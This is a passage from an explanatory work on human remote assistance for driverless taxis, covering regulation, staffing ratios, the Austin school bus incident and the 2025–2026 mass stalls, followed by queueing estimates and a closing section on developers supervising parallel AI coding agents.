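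A safe stop also doesn't finish the journey. One hazard in Trautmannsheimer's experiment was a traffic jam on a motorway, with a crash at the next exit. The automated car could drive only on motorways, so advising it to take a detour would not have been enough. Someone had to drive it off the motorway, round the obstruction and back on. A company with many such cases needs remote drivers or people who can travel to the car, and both spend far longer on each case than an assistant does. When a blackout stops many cars at once, they can block a city even if each stop would be harmless on its own.

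### Rules in Germany and California

Germany has had dedicated rules for remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, and they expire at the end of November 2030. Under the transport ministry's ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), the remote driver is legally the driver and may drive only one vehicle at a time.

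The ordinance sets a limit of 200 milliseconds for the delay from camera to screen plus the delay from the controls to the car's steering or brakes. If the total is longer, the driver has to slow down until the car travels no further during the delay than it would have travelled in 200 milliseconds at its original speed:

permitted speed = current speed × 200 / delay in milliseconds

With a delay of 250 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h must slow to 40. If the delay persists, the calculation repeats from the new speed and gives 32, then about 26, so a link that stays slightly too slow gradually slows the car to a crawl. The limit is strict by the standards of the experiments, since the Munich simulator's delay of 413 milliseconds would reduce a car's speed from 50 km/h to 24 in the first step.

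The rule is less consistent about how far a car travels during the delay. At the remote driving limit of 80 km/h, a car covers 4.4 metres in the permitted 200 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h with a 300-millisecond delay covers slightly less, 4.2 metres, but has to slow down.

The control station must display the current delay and the estimated stopping distance, including the distance the delay adds. Remote drivers must be in Germany, be at least 21 and have held the right class of licence for three years. They take a breath test before work, and equipment at the station monitors their attention. If the link fails, the car must reach a safe stop by itself. Remote driving may resume only after the cause has been found and fixed, a precaution against the kind of sudden restart that endangered workers in the mines.

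Even if each remote driver can handle only one car at a time, remote driving can still save labour when it covers only part of a trip. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* reports that a Berlin car-sharing company plans to use the ordinance to deliver rental cars to customers' doors, after which the customers drive themselves. If each delivery takes ten minutes and each rental an hour, one remote driver could in principle keep six customers supplied.

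California's 2018 rules had a single category, the remote operator, for someone outside the driver's seat who could drive the car or bring it to a safe stop, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted new regulations that separate remote drivers from remote assistants. Companies had complained that the draft definitions did not match industry practice, and the DMV aligned them with SAE J3016, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules.

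California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists licensing, permit and training standards for both groups. Some provisions take effect immediately and others later. The rules may still change. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reported in May that the California Teamsters, a union, had promised legal action and that leading politicians wanted to overturn the rules.

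The regulations also reintroduce some deadlines. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. A car waiting for advice may be harmless on most streets, but not when it blocks a fire engine. If a company kept its assistants busy nearly all the time and put these calls in the ordinary queue, it would miss the 30-second limit whenever several requests arrived together. It therefore needs either spare staff or a separate team, such as the one Waymo uses to work with emergency responders.

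## Robotaxi fleets and their remote staff, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 nearly every self-driving car on a public road carried a safety driver, an employee who watched the road and took over when the software failed, so each supervised one car at most. By February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, though nobody outside the company knows how many of those cars were running or how busy the agents were.

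### From the driver's seat to a shared pool

Safety drivers have the tedious job of watching a machine that seldom fails, and they don't always prevent a crash. In March 2018, a test car with a safety driver on board struck a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

At first, remote staff increase the number of people per car. A hypothetical company with 100 test cars, 100 safety drivers and five remote assistants has 105 people on duty. When the company takes the drivers out of the cars, the total drops at once to five. Not every company has done this. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in 2026 that Motional's cars typically still ran with a person on board.

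Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, according to an analysis by the newsletter The AV Market Strategist, republished by Human Progress. The newsletter attributes the rule to concerns about traffic safety and the political risk of putting millions of taxi drivers out of work. Compared with one driver per car, one operator for three vehicles saves 67% of the labour and one for 20 saves 95%, so the rule kept most robotaxi companies' savings well below what they hoped for. Regulators have since loosened it. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, said in early 2025 that it had reached 20 vehicles per remote operator and wanted 30 by the end of that year.

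### What Cruise revealed in 2023

The most detailed figures on how often robotaxis need help come from Cruise, an American company that published them when it no longer had a service to protect. In 2023, one of its cars ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and the company then grounded its whole fleet. Soon afterwards, The New York Times reported that a "vast operations staff" had supported the cars and stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles.

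Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. A spokesperson added that a session occurred every four to five miles and that there was typically one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

An assistant's utilisation is the number of cars they supervise multiplied by the share of time each car needs help. With 15 cars and 2% it is 30%, and with 20 cars and 4% it is 80%. If Cruise planned for 4% and kept assistants below the 70% limit mentioned earlier, each could supervise up to 17 cars, near the middle of the range the company gave.

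The figures also give a rough estimate of how long a session lasts. Assuming a car averages 12 miles an hour in city traffic, it covers 4.5 miles in 22.5 minutes, and three per cent of that time is about 40 seconds.

The sessions behind that average varied a lot. According to Vogt, quoted in Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet’s human remote assistance system*, the newspaper had counted how often a car opened a session. The car often opened one before it was certain to need help, and it resolved many of these sessions itself before anyone looked. Many others were requests to confirm that it could proceed, which took seconds. A few took much longer because someone had to guide the car through a tricky spot.

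Vogt also saw little financial reason to reduce remote assistance much further. At the hypothetical wage of $30 an hour used earlier, one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars costs $1.50 to $2 per car per hour, so halving the work would save at most $1 per car per hour. That figure covers only wages, and a company with thousands of cars also has to find, train and manage its assistants.

### How Waymo's pool answers a request

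A Waymo car that requests help from the pool usually resolves the question itself before an agent answers, and it can reject the agent's answer. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, published with letters from Aurora and five other companies, the car may send a request even when its software could confidently proceed, and the system passes each request only to a free agent certified for that kind of question.

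The easiest requests involve checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones involve finding a path round an obstacle. Agents must pass a test to be certified for each type of request, and Waymo retests them every six months. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws the certificate at once, and the agent must retrain before returning to live work.

A request that the car resolves without help still takes an agent's time if the agent has started reading it. Suppose an agent's share of the fleet sends 100 requests an hour, the cars resolve 80 without help, and each of the other 20 takes the agent 30 seconds. The agent is busy 17% of the time. If the agent also spends five seconds reading each of the 80 before the car resolves it, that rises to 28%.

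A large shared pool of agents makes quick answers possible without idle staff. Suppose each car sends three requests an hour, each needing 30 seconds of an agent's time, and there are 28 cars per agent. If every agent had their own 28 cars, the formula from the weaving shed gives an average wait of 46 seconds before the agent looked at a request. If 70 agents share all 1,960 cars, the average wait is less than a tenth of a second, because someone is nearly always free.

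Certificates reduce this gain. If only seven of the 70 agents are certified for one type of request, and those seven are busy 70% of the time, the average wait for them is about four seconds. That wait is harmless for most requests, but smaller groups of specialists need more spare time per person to answer quickly.

The pool also makes breaks easy. A tired agent can log out, and the system passes the work to someone else, whereas a mine controller with 25 trucks can't take a break unless a trained colleague is standing by. Waymo sets its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage.

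### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

After Waymo published its two numbers on 17 February 2026, many people concluded that they settled the argument about how independent the cars are. According to an analysis on Human Progress, anyone who still calls the cars remote-controlled "now has hard data to contend with", and Waymo's 43 cars per agent is well ahead of Pony.ai's 20.

The fleet figure includes cars that are parked, charging or in the workshop. Waymo didn't say how many those were, but it did say that its cars drive more than four million miles a week. That is about 23,800 miles an hour, averaged over day and night. Dividing by an assumed average speed, including stops at lights and waits for passengers, gives the number of cars on the road:

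| Assumed average speed | Cars on the road | Cars per agent on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 34 |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 |

A span of 43 would require all 3,000 cars to be on the road around the clock, averaging 8 miles an hour. A span of 20 to 25 seems more likely, which is close to what Pony.ai reported a year earlier and only slightly above Cruise's in 2023. The comparison with Pony.ai is rough because it may count its cars differently.

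Miles per agent-hour are a more reliable measure because they require no guess about speed. Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty, so agents can spend at most 10.6 seconds per mile on average. That is too little time for them to be driving the cars remotely mile after mile, which is consistent with what Waymo has always said.

But the ceiling still allows a lot of remote assistance. The published numbers are consistent with one request every four miles, about the rate Cruise reported in 2023, if agents are busy 70% of the time and each request takes 30 seconds. They are equally consistent with one every 40 miles if each request takes five minutes or the agents are mostly idle. The disclosure therefore rules out large-scale remote driving but gives almost no evidence about whether Waymo's cars need help less often than Cruise's did.

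The numbers are also getting old. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that two recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole fleet. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a count of agents since February, and dividing November's cars by February's staff would give a ratio that doesn't describe the fleet at either date. The agents' work has also changed, because Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide after cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. This removes one kind of request, along with a lot of fast, easy miles.

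Stumpf cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of agents to cars, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty. Filling each post around the clock takes about four people, so it would need nearly 1,900 agents in total, compared with about 280 in February. To keep just 70 on duty, as in February, Waymo would have to cut the work per car by 85%. It told Markey that requests per mile had already fallen materially and that it expected further improvement.

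### A span from assumed request rates

The companies keep their request rates secret, so an outsider can only calculate the span, or number of cars per agent, that a given rate would allow. The table is based on the assumption that agents should be busy at most 70% of the time, or 2,520 seconds an hour. The span is 2,520 divided by the product of the requests per car per hour and the seconds per request. All the rates and times are assumptions.

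| Requests per car per hour | 10 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 84 | 42 |
| 3 | 84 | 28 | 14 |
| 6 | 42 | 14 | 7 |

None of these rates is absurd, yet the largest span is 36 times the smallest. A span of 42 appears twice, once for a single one-minute request and once for six ten-second requests an hour, so a published ratio alone is not enough to work out the request rate.

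Making each request quicker to answer, for example by replacing "draw a path" with a yes-or-no question, increases the number of vehicles one agent can supervise as much as making requests rarer does. It is usually cheaper, but it gives the agent less time and context.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the next lane on the bus's side of the road.

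The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

Here the request made things worse, because the car had already stopped and might well have stayed there until the bus left if the agent had not answered, or had answered a minute later. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have briefly delayed an empty car, yet the question presented the two answers as equals. A company could require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car from a legal stop. Such stops are a small part of the traffic, so this would add little to the workload.

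The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause, so it is not known why the agent answered "No". Four drivers had already ignored the bus, which may have made the scene look like ordinary traffic. An agent who joins partway through a situation to answer a yes-or-no question, and whose handling time is measured, also has little reason to look for the children on the pavement, although Waymo scores its agents on correctness too.

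Neither cause that Markey's office raised, a foreign driving licence or a slow connection, seems likely. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, not in Novi. The bus stayed in place throughout the exchange, so a short delay would hardly have mattered.

The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. A month later the car in Austin detected that it might have to stop, but a person overrode it, so the known software fault does not fully explain that incident.

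Even very good agents will make some mistakes like this one. Suppose Waymo's cars send one request every four miles, or a million a week, and resolve 90% of them without help. Agents would then answer 100,000 a week, and if they were right 99.9% of the time, they would get 100 wrong. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, such as sending a clean car for cleaning. The car's sensors would catch many of the rest, but probably not another wrong "No" about a school bus.

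### The rest of the staff

About half of Waymo's 70 agents are in the United States. The US agents include the event response team, Waymo's most experienced remote staff, who deal with collisions, the police, passengers, towing and reports to regulators. These jobs take far longer than a few seconds. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The student had minor injuries. An agent handling an incident like this still counts as one of the 70, so fewer than 70 are answering ordinary requests, and each of those must cover more cars than the totals suggest.

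The figure leaves out other workers. When remote help fails, Motional may send field staff to the car. Waymo's list of local jobs includes mechanics, electricians, security guards and professional drivers who test the technology. The cars also need cleaning, and a depot worker's account in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) suggests that passengers leave unpleasant messes behind.

Waymo says the remote agents are a relatively small part of the staff behind its fleet. It gives no total, so the local staffing figures in this example are invented. If each of the six cities it then served had 300 local workers, with a quarter of them on duty at a time, 450 people would be at work besides the 70 agents. There would then be about six cars per person on duty, compared with 43 per remote agent. As in the mines, most of these people supervise nothing, so they don't belong in the span, but any estimate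 of how much labour a driverless taxi saves should include them. An ordinary taxi also needs a mechanic and a cleaner, though.

Empty driving spreads that labour over fewer paying passengers, because a car on its way to a pickup can also get stuck behind a delivery van. The car in Austin had nobody in it. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record of more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

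### Why the request rate stays secret

Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share in which a person's input changed the car's plan. All seven companies declined. Waymo said the data would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. It also said the raw number of requests was immaterial because the cars resolve most of them on their own. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because its rate changes constantly and companies measure it differently. Nuro cited security and privacy, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

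Markey's office replies that cars needing frequent human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public can't judge the risk without knowing how often they need it.

May Mobility makes a reasonable point about comparisons. Cruise and The New York Times published different figures for the same fleet, which Vogt attributed to the distinction between sessions a car opens and sessions a person works on. A company whose cars request help early and often could look worse than one whose cars keep driving when they should request it. If the raw count became a public score, companies would have a reason to make their cars request help less often, even in situations where they should, such as in front of a school bus.

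But that is a reason to publish better figures rather than none. Agent time per thousand miles would show how much human work the cars need, however a company defines a request. The share of answers that later turned out to be wrong would be a better guide to safety than either agent time or the request rate. Waymo already records every interaction and checks samples for quality, so it should be able to produce both the agent time and the error rate. The competitive harm is harder to dismiss, because a rate that reveals the state of the software to the public also reveals it to rivals. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence, but then the public would have to trust the regulator's summary.

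In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator was preparing a bill with "robust reporting requirements" for remote assistance and standards for staff location, staff qualifications and maximum delay.

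## When many vehicles need help at once: the mass stalls of 2022 to 2026

A pool of remote agents can answer robotaxis quickly because the cars usually need help at different times. That advantage is lost in correlated exceptions, when a shared cause makes many cars need help at once, and calculations that assume independent stops no longer apply.

Robotaxis have been stalling in groups since at least 2022. In late June of that year, more than half a dozen Cruise cars stopped together on a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours. In August 2023, about ten stopped in the city's North Beach district, and Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. In the months before, the heads of the city's transport and fire departments had passed on dozens of reports of stalled robotaxis, according to Fortune. A company can send people out to drive ten cars away, but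 the later stalls involved far more.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The software can usually do this alone, but some cars requested confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding and waited at the intersection for the reply.

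Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following week, says they worked well in smaller outages. A single dark junction produces a handful of requests, but this time hundreds of cars were driving through an area full of them.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the service's regulators:

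| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | First traffic lights fail, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

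Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set at about 5 p.m., but that may be a coincidence.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area, though not all at once. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, counts at least 63 retrievals, about 4% of the stops, so the two accounts agree. SFCTA seems to confuse stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

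The commission's definition covers only stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that confirming this would require reviewing each stop by hand, and says the total may include cars held up by congestion, other people's erratic driving and ordinary traffic. That is plausible on an evening of gridlock, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the number of long stops caused by the queue for advice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, there were more than four crossings for each stop.

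The 96% figure counts a car as having resolved its stop even if it blocked a junction for 40 minutes before driving away, so it does not show that the stops did little harm. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although two weeks earlier it had told Senator Markey how many it had of each.

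According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline. California's 30-second limit for such calls came four months later.

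Police officers and firefighters moved at least two of the cars themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

Koopman, the critic quoted earlier, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' software. The filing largely supports him. The cars could cross most dark junctions, but Waymo had required some of them to request confirmation first and could not respond fast enough. Koopman also thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began, nearly an hour before it did, according to the company's timeline.

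### Eight hundred cars and thirty agents

Waymo has not published how many requests came in or how many agents were answering them, but an invented example shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose 800 cars share 30 agents, and each request takes an agent half a minute. Together the agents can answer 60 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends three requests per hour of driving, or about 40 a minute across all 800 cars. The agents are busy two-thirds of the time, and the average wait is less than a tenth of a second.

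Then the traffic lights fail, and each car requests help after every six minutes of driving. While all 800 cars are moving, they send 800/6 = 133 requests a minute. The agents can answer only 60 a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 73 cars a minute.

It stops growing eventually, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The number of stopped cars levels off when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the agents can answer:

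cars moving = 60 requests per minute × 6 minutes = 360

cars stopped = 800 − 360 = 440

time stopped per request = 440 / 60 = 7.3 minutes

The last line again follows from Little's law. Of the 440 stopped cars, agents are helping 30 and the other 410 are waiting. A car now alternates between six minutes of driving and seven minutes of standing still. The request rate has risen only 3.3-fold, but the wait has grown from a fraction of a second to almost seven minutes.

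This happens quickly. About 250 cars are standing still after five minutes, and about 360 after ten.

An agent who answers two requests a minute can keep 40 cars moving if each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, as on a normal day, but only 12 if each drives for six minutes, as in the blackout. The company has nearly 27 cars per agent, which is comfortably below the first limit but more than double the second.

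A planner who staffs for the average request rate would not notice a blackout like this, because one six-hour blackout a year raises a car's average rate for the year by less than 0.2%. To get through those six hours with agents busy 70% of the time, the company would need 88 agents on duty, 58 more than usual. Each round-the-clock post takes four people to fill, so the company would have to employ another 232. At the hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, they would cost about $15 million a year, nearly all of it for hours when they aren't needed.

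The example is also optimistic because it assumes that a car moves off as soon as it gets an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. A car that gets an answer still can't move if the car in front is waiting for its own. If a third of the answers go to blocked cars that have to request help again, the agents free only 40 cars a minute. That leaves 240 cars moving and 560 stopped, and the average stop lasts 14 minutes, nearly twice as long as before. Smith has also observed that the industry often lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and he warns that delays can then grow well beyond what the shortage of staff would cause.

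### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer says at least 100 cars stopped. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stationary cars, but the police reported no injuries.

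The traffic lights in Wuhan were working, and the vehicles all stalled because of a problem in the company's own system. The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure". City officials promised to publish the results of an investigation. By early September, Apollo Go had not disclosed what went wrong or how it had fixed it, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

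Unofficial explanations suggest that the cars lost their connection to the company's computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, says in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) that lost communication is more likely than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a column published 100 days after the stall, treats this as established and adds that the lost connection triggered a safety routine that stopped each car where it was. A recorded message in one car also mentioned a "network issue".

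If that explanation is right, more agents could not have freed the cars, because their advice would not have reached them. In San Francisco the cars could still receive answers, so more agents would have shortened the wait.

Staff were hard to reach in Wuhan too, but most of the people waiting there were passengers. One of them, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated ring road and that his calls to customer service went unanswered. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took almost two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. Another rider pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). But a third, who had waited ten minutes for help that the screen had promised within five, pressed the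 button and reached someone within seconds.

Lu's car moved off the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded. That counts against the theory that the car had lost its link, unless the link had come back by then. It also suggests that the car could have left the fast lanes much earlier.

Stopping in a live traffic lane is a poor way to reach a safe state. Smith has argued for years that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person. If it merely pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it is arguably better labeled level 3, which relies on a person to take over.

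Chinese regulators reacted much more strongly than American ones had. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that three government agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis, told them to carry out reviews, and stopped issuing new licences. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, the freeze kept companies from adding cars, starting pilot projects or entering more cities, though Reuters could not confirm the report at the time.

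Licensing resumed in July, when the self-driving company Momenta received a permit to test in Shenzhen, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). In August, Apollo Go's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts.

The freeze was temporary, but a draft national standard, finished in June, could have a lasting effect. It would be mandatory and would require a car to handle the situation on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would cover slow answers from remote staff, as in San Francisco, as well as lost connections. It is hard to decide what a car must be able to do alone. Requiring it to pull over is reasonable on a road with a hard shoulder, but a narrow elevated road may have no room.

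### Remedies for a surge

A company can respond to a surge by adding agents, by reducing the number of requests or by taking cars off the road. In the invented blackout, each of these has a large effect:

| Change | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 440 | 7.3 minutes |
| 60 agents instead of 30 | 710 | 90 | 45 seconds |
| Half as many requests per car | 720 | 80 | 80 seconds |
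| 400 cars instead of 800 | 350 | 50 | 50 seconds |

Halving the requests keeps as many cars moving as doubling the staff, without hiring anyone. In the last row, the company removes 400 cars, half its fleet, and still has almost as many in motion, because those cars were only adding to the queue.

Waymo has chosen to reduce the number of confirmation requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals, so they send fewer. This looks like the best remedy for a blackout, and there would have been plenty of time to use it in December, since the first lights failed at noon. It removes a safeguard, because more cars will cross dark junctions without an agent's confirmation. But agents also make mistakes, as in the case of the school bus in Austin, and a car waiting in the middle of a junction is a hazard too.

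A blackout flag doesn't help when something else, such as flooding, strands the cars. On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars got stuck and held up traffic (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). This time Waymo had followed the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. It paused again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before another storm and unusually high tides arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

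Pausing service in advance avoids the queue, but the company loses all its fares during the pause and riders have to find other transport. Pausing also requires a forecast. An earthquake, Koopman's example, would be harder to handle because nobody would have hours to clear the streets, and damage to the mobile network could also disconnect the cars.

For surges without a forecast, Waymo has set up internal alerts that go off when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example, 250 cars have stopped within five minutes, too soon for staff to meet first, so an alert would help only if it set the blackout flag or blocked new trips almost automatically. Waymo's real surge seems to have left more time, since nearly an hour passed before the company suspended the service.

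Zoox's letter to Markey says the company withdraws robotaxis when remote staff are too busy. This is a more general trigger because nobody has to foresee the cause, so it would work for a blackout, a flood or a badly tested software update. But cars are slow to leave. A car with a passenger has to finish its trip or find somewhere to stop, and on the way it may cross several junctions where the traffic lights are out and request help at some of them. Cars already waiting for help can't leave until someone answers. Zoox would therefore have to start withdrawing cars well before its staff are fully occupied. It has not said how busy staff must be before it does so, or whether it has tried this in a large surge.

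Triage, which means answering the most urgent requests first, can prevent the worst delays with little extra waiting for the other cars, although it doesn't free more cars overall. Suppose one request in 20 comes from a car that is blocking an ambulance or standing in a dangerous place. With 30 agents, one becomes free every second on average, so an urgent car moved to the front of the queue waits about a second instead of almost seven minutes. The other cars each wait about 20 seconds longer.

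The main difficulty is recognising which cars need help most urgently. A car's software may not detect that the vehicle behind it is an ambulance on a call. The ambulance crew knows, so triage depends on the hotline, but in December the city's dispatchers were on hold with this kind of information. Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a system for prioritising problems, had given its hotline staff more training and would keep a line open during large events. It did not tell the city when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

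Reserve staff are expensive if they serve one city, but a pool of agents that covers several cities already contains a reserve, provided the trouble stays local. Suppose the company in the example runs the same service in four cities, with 120 agents answering requests from all of them. If one city loses power, the agents' spare time from the other three keeps the average wait to seconds. If two cities lose power at once, or if most agents lack the certificate for questions about traffic lights, the long queue returns, and cars in the unaffected cities wait in it too. If Waymo already shared its agents between cities in December, the surge was too large even for a shared pool.

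Waymo also cites a permanent team of incident managers and more than 100 specialists on call. They can coordinate a response, but Waymo does not say in the filing that they answer requests from cars. No one at a desk can drive away a car that will not move. If each of the 63 retrievals took half an hour, including travel through gridlocked streets, ten people would have needed more than three hours to complete them.

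## People overseeing parallel AI agents, 2025 to 2026

A software developer can create a queue on an ordinary day by starting more AI agents than they can keep up with, whereas robotaxi companies got their worst queues from blackouts and system failures.

With older coding assistants, a developer asked for a few lines of code, read the answer and asked again. A coding agent takes on a whole task, editing files, running tests and trying to fix whatever fails while the developer waits. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft and found that they usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. One developer who ran five or six agents, however, was nearly always answering their questions and said it felt like full-time coding again.

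Gergely Orosz, in *New trend*, noticed more engineers trying to supervise AI agents in parallel in autumn 2025. The only people he had heard of doing it successfully were senior engineers, whose days already consisted largely of code reviews and interruptions.

### One session with three agents

Long and colleagues describe a session with an invented developer, Amelia, who has five small jobs in two programs. On a support website, she wants to fix how a list of tickets splits into pages, let users export the list, and improve the screen that appears when the list is empty. In a data-import tool, she wants to add retries after a failure and tests for those retries.

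Amelia can start only three of the five jobs immediately. Her planning software shows that the page fix and the export feature change the same file, so two agents working on them at once could make conflicting edits. The tests depend on how the retries turn out. She gives each of the three jobs to its own agent, with a separate copy of the code.

About a minute later, the agent working on retries asks whether the program should abandon the whole import or skip the faulty record when the retries run out. This decision affects how the product behaves, so Amelia makes it and the agent carries on. Later, the agent working on the empty screen reports that it has finished, and the retry agent asks a second question. Amelia checks the screen, accepts it and answers the question. When the page fix is done, she checks that too, and only then starts the export feature.

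Depending on the settings, she might also have to approve actions along the way, such as running a command. In a team, finished work normally becomes a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main code.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (*The Work Behind Delegation*, 2026) watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own projects and divided the work into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, giving new instructions, fixing things by hand, and updating the notes and rules that agents reuse. The older model of supervisory control they built on has no separate stage for waiting.

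### Two agents in March, a dozen in June

The best-known reports of limits come from engineers who write about their own work. Simon Willison was sceptical of running agents in parallel at first, because he could review and merge only one significant change at a time. In November 2025 he ran six at once, which he called probably his most extreme case yet. All six had the same instructions for upgrading six similar programs, so he had only one problem to keep in mind. In February 2026 he lost a feature because he couldn't remember where an agent had built it. He later found the code in the agent's logs.

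By April, Willison was saying that a person who starts four agents in the morning is "wiped out" by 11 a.m., according to Addy Osmani's *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026). Osmani put his own limit at three or four. He blamed both switching between tasks and the constant worry that an agent he hadn't checked for twenty minutes might be going wrong.

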